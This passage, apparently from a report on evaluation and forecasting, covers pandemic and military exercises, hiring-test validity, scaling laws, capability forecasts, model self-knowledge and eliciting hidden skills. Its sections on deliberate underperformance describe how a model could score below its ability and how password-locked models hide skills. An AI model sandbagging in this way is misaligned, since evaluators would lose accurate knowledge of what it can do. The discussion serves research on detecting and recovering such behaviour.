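| US: slow recognition of the danger | No, the scenario began too late | Nothing |

Someone who wanted only to predict performance could have learned a lot from these exercises. Where officials ignored a finding, what it predicted happened. The exercises in the rows marked "no" are the serious failures of measurement, because a good result would have been as uninformative as a bad one.

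### The fleet that sank and sailed again

An exercise can also mislead when the people running it want a particular answer. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge to test new methods of warfare that relied on rapid information and precise strikes. The exercise involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an unnamed enemy in the Persian Gulf.

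Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans could not intercept them. When their fleet approached, he attacked it with a mass of missiles and small boats. Sixteen American ships sank in the simulation.

The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. In *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the political scientist Micah Zenko describes how they then restricted the enemy, for instance by telling Van Riper's side to leave air defences where the Americans could destroy them and not to fire on certain aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stepped down from his command in protest. The military's final report acknowledged that such constraints had in effect scripted an American victory.

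Refloating the ships was reasonable, because thousands of troops had come to train for three weeks and would have learned little by going home. Defenders of the exercise also argue that the simulation had been unfair to the fleet, because peacetime shipping rules kept it closer to shore than it would have sailed in a war. But the organisers also restricted the enemy, so they should not have counted the victory as evidence for the new methods.

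For example, suppose an observer thinks a force's methods are equally likely to be good or bad. If a force with good methods wins 90 per cent of the time and one with bad methods wins 30 per cent of the time, a victory should raise the observer's confidence that the methods are good from 50 to 75 per cent. If the rules help so much that even a force with bad methods wins 85 per cent of the time, the same victory should raise it only to 51 per cent.

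### How well a sample of work predicts the job

Exercises like these are too few and too varied to yield a general figure for how well they predict. Employers have much better figures because they test many applicants and can later see how those they hired perform. In a *work sample*, an applicant does part of the job, such as building a short wall for a bricklaying job. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules.

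Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens revised the main estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Employers mostly hire people with high scores, so researchers rarely see how low scorers would have done, which can make a test look less useful than it is. Earlier reviews scaled up their figures to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argue that these corrections were often too large, because many of the studies tested existing staff who had not been selected by that test. Newer data also helped lower the estimate for work samples, since a 2005 review by Philip Roth and colleagues had already reached the lower figure.

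In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 earlier reviews of how closely people's ratings of their own abilities matched their performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29. People judged themselves more accurately on specific, familiar tasks than on broad abilities.

| Method | Correlation with performance, 1998 estimate | Later estimate | Chance that the higher-rated of two people performs better |
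|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Self-rating | – | 0.29 | 59% |

The last column converts the later estimates, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Work samples have a surprisingly small lead over self-ratings, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the work-sample figures come from comparisons with supervisors' ratings of a whole job, which depend on effort and office politics as well as skill. Many self-rating studies instead use a test of the same narrow ability that people had just rated. People in those studies also had little reason to lie, whereas a job applicant or a ministry asking for money does, and a work sample is much harder to exaggerate than a self-rating.

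A correlation of 0.3 is useful for making many decisions but nearly useless for making one. If an employer uses such a test to hire the 10 highest scorers out of 100 applicants, the average hire should perform at about the 70th percentile of all applicants, which is a real gain from an afternoon's testing. For a single applicant who scored better than 84 per cent of the others, the best guess is that she will perform at the 62nd percentile, but the range that would cover 95 per cent of people with her score runs from the 6th percentile to the 98th. A correlation also describes only how well a test ranks candidates, so the best of a hundred trainee pilots may still not be fit to fly.

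The ministry with a city to vaccinate is like someone making one decision. These figures are also a poor fit for it because a ministry may lose its chief planner tomorrow, whereas a bricklayer will have much the same skill next month. On the other hand, a rehearsal might predict better for an organisation than a work sample does for a person, because a large campaign averages over thousands of people and one nurse's bad day matters less. The Global Health Security Index has a correlation of similar size with corrected deaths (−0.39), but the index is an inventory, and nobody seems to have collected a comparable figure for exercises.

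### Conditions that make the result worth having

Without such a figure, the best way to judge an exercise is to ask which of the real difficulties it included. An exercise without notice is more informative than one that people can prepare for. Some participants in Cygnus had run workshops beforehand, and others brought plans that they had written only in the previous few months. Such preparation is good training, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how the same people would do without warning. Cygnus found serious weaknesses despite the preparation, which is much stronger evidence than a good result would have been.

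The load matters because organisations often fail only when several demands arrive at once. In a British exercise in 2015, four hospital centres were confident that they could treat one Ebola patient, but serious problems emerged when they considered several at the same time. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency-planning groups took part in Cygnus, whereas a real pandemic would have involved all of them. Public Health England warned that its managers could not have given every group the support they gave those eight.

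Even a real emergency can mislead if it puts little strain on the response. Swine flu was mild for most people, and the Inquiry found that it had given British governments a false sense of security. An official review in 2010 had praised the response but warned that a worse disease would probably have overwhelmed it sooner.

Duration is the hardest condition to reproduce. Health workers in the real pandemic worked under extreme pressure for months, and a three-day exercise cannot show who will resign in the fifth month. Britain's latest exercise, Pegasus, covered a pandemic from its start. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), it took participants through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new virus on three separate days in autumn 2025, with a recovery phase to follow in 2026. But participants had three weeks to rest between the days, so the exercise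 did not reproduce sustained pressure. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the UK government promises a full report in winter 2026.

An independent opponent helps because people who write both the plan and the test tend to overlook the same things in each. The Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the planning of every pandemic exercise. Organisers also have to allow the opponent to win, which they did not do in Millennium Challenge, even though the opponent was excellent.

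All of this costs money, and some of it does harm. A hospital that held a full-scale drill without notice would have to neglect real patients. The Inquiry accepts that exercises are expensive and distract officials from urgent work, but thinks regular large ones are worth holding. A cheaper approach is to test only one doubtful part of the task under realistic conditions. If the ministry mainly doubts that it can reach its nurses at short notice, it can telephone all of them one Sunday evening and count how many could come.

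### Rehearsing a halt

AI developers have promised to hold drills. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how the company would respond under commercial pressure. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it would run exercises for several incident scenarios, including pausing the training of a model. Neither company appears to have published an account of a drill that sets out who took part, how long they needed and what went wrong. They may well have held some, but outsiders can't learn from them without such an account, and Cygnus shows that even insiders easily lose track of unpublished findings.

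The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has been somewhat more open. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which officials and companies talked through what they would do. The first lasted four hours. In January 2025 the agency published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. Tabletop exercises can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to make the first call, but they cannot show whether anyone would notice the incident, and noticing was the slowest step at OpenAI in 2026.

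Halting a training run looks unusually easy to rehearse, because a developer can save the run's progress, stop the machines and start them again. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping it for an hour would cost $200,000, a small sum for a company that can afford the run. An outside monitor could raise the alarm at a time it chose, measure how long the developer took to stop, and check whether the person on duty had the authority to give the order and whether copies of the model were still running elsewhere.

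Such a drill would not test the hardest part of a real halt, which is giving up a product launch or explaining a month's delay to investors based on ambiguous evidence, because everyone would know that training could resume in an hour. The monitor could make the drill more realistic by presenting a disputed warning instead of an order to stop, and by not saying how long the halt would last.

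## Forecasting what an AI system will be able to do

A developer can rehearse a halt with the staff and machines it already has, but it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. If training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or if thieves might steal the model as soon as training ends, the developer would like to know beforehand what the model will be able to do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said about predicting capabilities in 2023: "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us." OpenAI had by then predicted another property of GPT-4 very accurately.

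### The error that falls on schedule

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Its average error at this is called the loss. As developers use more computing, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the computing used in training, and researchers estimate a, b and c by training small models. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

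For example, suppose a is 1, b is 0.05 and c is 2, and C counts multiples of the computing used for the smallest model. The smallest model then has a loss of 3.00, one with ten times the computing has 2.89, and one with a hundred times has 2.79. A researcher who had trained only these three could predict a loss of 2.63 for a model with 10,000 times the computing. The typical probability that a model gives to the right next token would rise from 5 per cent for the smallest model to about 7 per cent for this one. The forecast is precise, but the researcher couldn't tell from it whether the model could write a working program.

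An exponent of about 0.05 is realistic, since *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported one close to it. Some of the trends in that paper held over a more than ten-million-fold range, but each curve describes one method of training. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the earlier work had misjudged how to divide computing between larger models and more text. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

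OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on computer code excluded from the training data. The actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

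OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a capability, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. The report shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On a different test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4, but GPT-4 did very well, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have greatly underestimated its score.

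Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it registered the coding forecast before training finished, because it published the forecast only afterwards. OpenAI also gave no comparable forecasts for the professional exams whose results it reported.

### Why a smooth curve can produce a sudden success

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly did well. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of sums with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper defines an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

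Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the thirtieth power, the same arithmetic as for the ministry's twenty steps.

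| Accuracy per token | Average number right out of 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 97.5% | 29.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

A tester who asked the 80 per cent model 100 questions would probably see no correct answers and might conclude that it had learned nothing. A score that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

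The argument about scoring seems right, but the jump is still real for users. A program with one wrong character may not run, so a user may get nothing from a model with 90 per cent accuracy per token and a great deal from one with 99 per cent. The argument helps a forecaster only if she can measure accuracy per token and knows how fast it will improve. Suppose accuracy per token starts at 80 per cent and computing increases a thousandfold. If errors halve with every tenfold increase, the model will get a whole 30-token answer right 47 per cent of the time. If errors fall by only a third each time, it will do so 16 per cent of the time.

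Scores on multiple-choice tests are even harder to forecast. In a later paper (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. The probability of the right answer can rise and still be lower than that of a wrong option.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when models' ability at a task would jump. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate where the jump would come without it. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. OpenAI's predictions covered a thousandfold increase, but OpenAI chose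 problems that its small models could already sometimes solve.

More recent attempts to predict scores have had mixed results. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) claims good fits across a thousandfold range of computing, though it built its curves on variants of Llama 2, by then an old model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that task scores are still hard to predict reliably. It cites Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that scores followed a simple scaling curve in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) aims only to estimate roughly the best score that developers can get from a given amount of computing. That may be more useful for safety, where the worry is what the best model could do.

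### Rating the demands of a task

People who already have a model often want to know whether it will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. An average score doesn't help much, because a model that solves 80 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test may be nearly certain to solve one of them and nearly certain to fail another.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the demands of a question to predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds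 and 0 for reasoning with numbers. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict success from these ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, with both questions picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares predictions based on the demand ratings with those of two programs that used the text of the question instead. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

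| What the program had not seen before | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions from the demand ratings worsened less than those from the other methods when the questions became unfamiliar, which suggests that the ratings capture something general. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. But prediction got worse for the models that reason at length before they answer, which are among the systems whose limits people most want to know. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think predictions got worse on unfamiliar material mainly because their questions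 were not varied enough to cover the many combinations of demands. They also had too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. More varied and harder questions might fix the problem.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work for general readers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, which fell to 0.83 on new benchmarks. AUROC measures how well the predictions rank questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong, not the share of predictions that are correct.

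Coding agents, which work through many steps with tools, are harder to predict than models that answer single questions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from school examinations that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. An agent has a 50 per cent chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73 per cent when its ability is one point higher, and 88 per cent when it is two points higher. The researchers estimate a new task's difficulty from its description, tests and reference solution. They also split an agent's ability between the language model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, so they can predict results for a model and scaffold that nobody has tested together.

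Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, point out that AUROC can make such predictions look better than they are when a study pools many agents. In their data, a forecaster who assumed that all tasks were equally difficult still scored 0.72 by knowing which agents were better. One who also knew the average difficulty of each benchmark scored 0.81, despite being unable to tell apart any two tasks in the same benchmark. Ge and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing their method with a baseline that uses only each agent's past success rate. Zhou and colleagues report figures for one model at a time, so differences between models cannot inflate them, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks still could.

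Krsteski and Meyer tested how well predictions made before any run could rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The predictions' rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.40 when their program had access to other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it did not. If the scores follow bell curves, a forecaster this accurate would correctly pick the harder of two tasks about 64 per cent of the time in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. This is close to the accuracy employers get from work samples. The predictions need about a twenty-fifth of the tokens that ten trial runs per task would use.

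A forecaster who can tell which tasks are hard may still be unable to predict which attempts will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task. Programs that used the early part of a run to predict whether it would fail scored only 0.50 to 0.55. They would need to score about 0.84 or more before stopping the runs they flagged would save money.

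### Asking the model

The easiest way to forecast whether a model can answer a question is to ask the model itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the chance that they would get it right. The estimates were good for the kinds of question the models had trained on but less reliable for new kinds.

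In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family.

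The same researchers then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that each model could do about half. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often and roughly broke even. Sonnet had mainly become more cautious, which is enough to help when failures are expensive. It had hardly got better at recognising which tasks it could do.

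The overconfidence can be large on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. Each model estimated the chance of success before the work and again after seeing the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the repair | AUROC of estimates made before the work |
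|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 |

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 per cent. Surprisingly, all three models were slightly better at picking out their successes before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the model's confidence, much as a well-written plan can reassure an inspector. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 0.62 has an uncertainty range of 0.50 to 0.75.

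Overconfidence by itself is easy to correct. If a model's estimated chance of success is always 99 per cent but it succeeds 22 per cent of the time, anyone with its record can replace 99 with 22. The new figure is right on average but no more help in choosing which tasks to give the model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates it made after attempting the tasks cut their average error from 42 percentage points to 1, but this kind of rescaling does not change how the tasks rank by estimated chance of success.

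Asking models about something other than their confidence may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, self-reports of effort and ability predicted success better than self-reported confidence. However, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a whole task were comparatively unreliable. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), skill at reasoning does not seem to give a model self-knowledge.

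Training can improve self-knowledge considerably, at least in small models. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for deciding correctly whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. On a scale where 1 means perfect decisions, the smallest model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.46 to 0.67 in science. A cruder method, which taught models to give only the decision, reduced their mathematical ability to about a third of its original level. Because training a model to forecast its own success may change what it can do, developers need to test it again afterwards.

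Poor self-knowledge makes it harder for a model to hide its ability from testers. To score exactly 50 per cent on purpose, for example, a model would need to predict which questions it could answer. If it predicted that 90 per cent of its honest attempts would be right, it would attempt about 56 per cent of the questions and deliberately fail the rest. If only 60 per cent of those attempts were right, it would score about 33 per cent. Barkan and colleagues think testers could probably detect such a shortfall in current models, but they warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

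### Following a trend

Another way to forecast is to extend a line through past results, ignoring how models work. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR took about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails half of hour-long tasks, and may spend more or less than an hour on each. One leading model had a horizon of about an hour, but only about 15 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

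METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noticed that recent models seemed to be improving faster, but based its main forecast on the longer record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's later table, so we can calculate what different doubling times would have predicted for February 2026.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
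|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's first estimate | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months, a common estimate in 2026 | 8 hours |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | 17 hours |

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. The seven-month line was too low by a factor of more than three, and the 89-day line was too high by about 40 per cent, even though METR had calculated it from nearly the whole year's results. The measurement is also uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only five or six weeks, so the choice of doubling time affects the date much more.

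METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model fails. By the spring of 2026, it had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters can still extend the trend line to tasks that take a week or a month, but nobody can check it there until someone has built and timed such tasks.

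The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has made similar estimates for computer security. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had shortened that estimate, and the newest models did better than even the revised trend. Two low forecasts in a row suggest that growth is speeding up, but they could also mean that one or two unusually good models came out within a short period. The attack on Hugging Face that summer illustrates the harm that underestimating these capabilities can do.

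### What forecasters got right and wrong

People can consider factors that extrapolating from past data leaves out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. But their record on AI so far is poor, and they have mostly underestimated test scores.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on shorter-term questions. According to the institute's 2025 review, the superforecasters had given an AI system an average 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts in the field had given it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave an average chance of about 10 per cent to what happened,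 and the experts about 25 per cent.

An event can happen even if a forecaster was right to give it a 2 per cent chance, but when four events given low probabilities all happen, the forecasts look mistaken. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than four separate mistakes would be, because one burst of progress in language models would have raised all four scores. The experts did better than the superforecasters, so knowing the field seems to have helped a little.

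Experts can even misjudge what AI systems can already do. In another study from 2025, the institute asked when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected this after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. In 2026 the institute still thought, based on recent test results, that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

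Some forecasts have been too high. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four test scores for the following summer. The forecasters expected 70 per cent on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering, and the best result was 67, although on a set of competition mathematics problems they expected about 13 per cent and the result was 50. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the middle of 2025, but the best announced scores that August were about 75 per cent. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion.

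These examples are too few to show whether forecasts usually err in one direction, and the questions are not a random sample. Organisers tend to ask about tests that current systems fail, so if the next generation passes one easily, all the forecasters who expected slow progress are wrong at the same time. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that evaluators had no track record of forecasting capabilities from their tests. There are now some results to score, but hardly any concern a dangerous capability.

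### How far ahead a forecast can reach

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold range of computing, using small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4, shortly before or alongside it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing used for the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about six years, and the fourfold range of Snell and colleagues takes a year or less. A developer who fitted a curve like OpenAI's today could not use it to predict a model six years from now, because the methods and the training text will have changed by then.

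A developer about to train a model with a similar method and four times as much compute as its last one can probably predict the new model's loss very closely. It can also make a useful forecast of the model's average score on a test that its small models sometimes pass, if the test has many questions and gives credit for partial success. If all its small models fail a test, the developer should allow for anything from no progress to a high score, unless extra training on the task has already brought out the ability in the small models. After training, better tools can raise the score without changing the model.

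Once a model exists, its developer can predict which questions of a familiar kind it will answer correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.84. These predictions are somewhat less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of question, and much less so for whether a particular attempt at a long task will succeed. For the industry as a whole, the METR record suggests that a one-year forecast of the time horizon can be wrong by a factor of three. Anyone planning for harm should therefore treat the date on a trend line as the middle of a wide range and prepare for the early end.

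## How test results compare with what AI systems can do

Once a model exists, evaluators can run it instead of extrapolating from smaller ones, but for dangerous abilities they still have to use proxy tasks or simulations. The results can understate a model's ability if the testers failed to get its best work, or overstate it if the test left out what makes the real task hard.

### One model, several scores

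A model's score depends on how testers word the request, which tools and how much computing they allow it, and whether they give it extra training first. A model that is bad at long division does much better with a calculator. Allowing several attempts also helps if a checking program can pick out the right answer.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. They asked how much more computing a developer would have needed in the original training to raise the score by the same amount:

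compute-equivalent gain = training computing needed to reach the better score without the technique ÷ training computing actually used

For example, researchers gave a small model called Toolformer extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. The gain from the extra training was therefore equivalent to increasing the computing used in training more than 20-fold.

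| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Working through a problem step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a separate checker | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

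Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If the computing used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a gain of 5 equals about a year of that growth.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Often these were the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers tend to report the tests on which their own techniques did well. The gains are also limited to certain tasks. Giving a model a calculator, for example, does not improve its French. And developers now train models to reason step by step, so nobody can simply add the 2023 gains to a 2026 score. The survey is better evidence that scores can rise a lot after training than of how much today's scores will rise.

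The software around a model, called a scaffold, also makes it harder to compare models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same set of assistant tasks. It points out that a published score reflects both what the model can do and what the scaffold allows.

### What a larger budget reveals

Computing time is the easiest of these choices to study, because testers can change it while keeping everything else the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to successfully attack The Last Ones, its simulated network. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

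Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. The successes lost to the budget are all on long tasks, which lowers estimates of how long a task a model can complete.

In another study, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the person running the model. Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

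The technology news site The Decoder reports that in AISI's research, about 8 per cent of computer security tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. On software engineering tests, success rates rose by about 25 per cent when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found only weak gains from extra computing on a set of health questions. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, which extra computing would not have supplied, but the scaffold or the automated marking could also have been at fault.

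AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Such budgets are harder for an evaluator to afford than for an attacker, because the evaluator has to test many tasks. If a million tokens cost $5, a run of 100 million would cost $500. An evaluator running each of 200 tasks ten times would pay $1 million, while an attacker with one target could make ten attempts for $5,000.

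Even with a generous budget, a test can mislead if the model gets stuck before it reaches the part the test is meant to measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete an AISI exercise called Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

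### Recovering a skill that a model withholds

A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. Evaluators hope that fine-tuning, which is extra training on a fairly small set of examples, will restore its full performance. This is difficult to check on an ordinary model. If its score stays low after fine-tuning, the skill may be absent or the training may have failed to bring it out. If the score rises, the training may have taught the model something new.

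In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose true ability they knew. They trained each model to work normally when a request contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

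Fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Examples from one easily recognised group of problems also recovered hidden performance on other groups.

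The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used a weaker model's answers as examples, the locked model did better than the weaker model but remained below its own true level, and adding more of these examples did not close the gap. If the testers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they could reward the model for good answers instead. This recovered most of the skill, as long as the examples were not too poor.

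The method is least reliable when a model can do something that no available person can do well, because the testers then have no good examples and may not recognise a good answer. For a dangerous skill, this could be the case they most want to settle.

The locked models were also small, and the researchers had hidden the skills by one kind of training. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built models whose hidden skills were harder to recover. Better prompts still recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. Neither study shows how often real models perform below their ability, because the researchers created that behaviour deliberately. The studies do support the rule that an evaluator with access to fine-tuning and good examples should use them before concluding that a skill is absent.

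### Old models in new papers

Most people learn what AI can do from published studies, and those studies often test models that are no longer the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They rated the models with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, and compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests.

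The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

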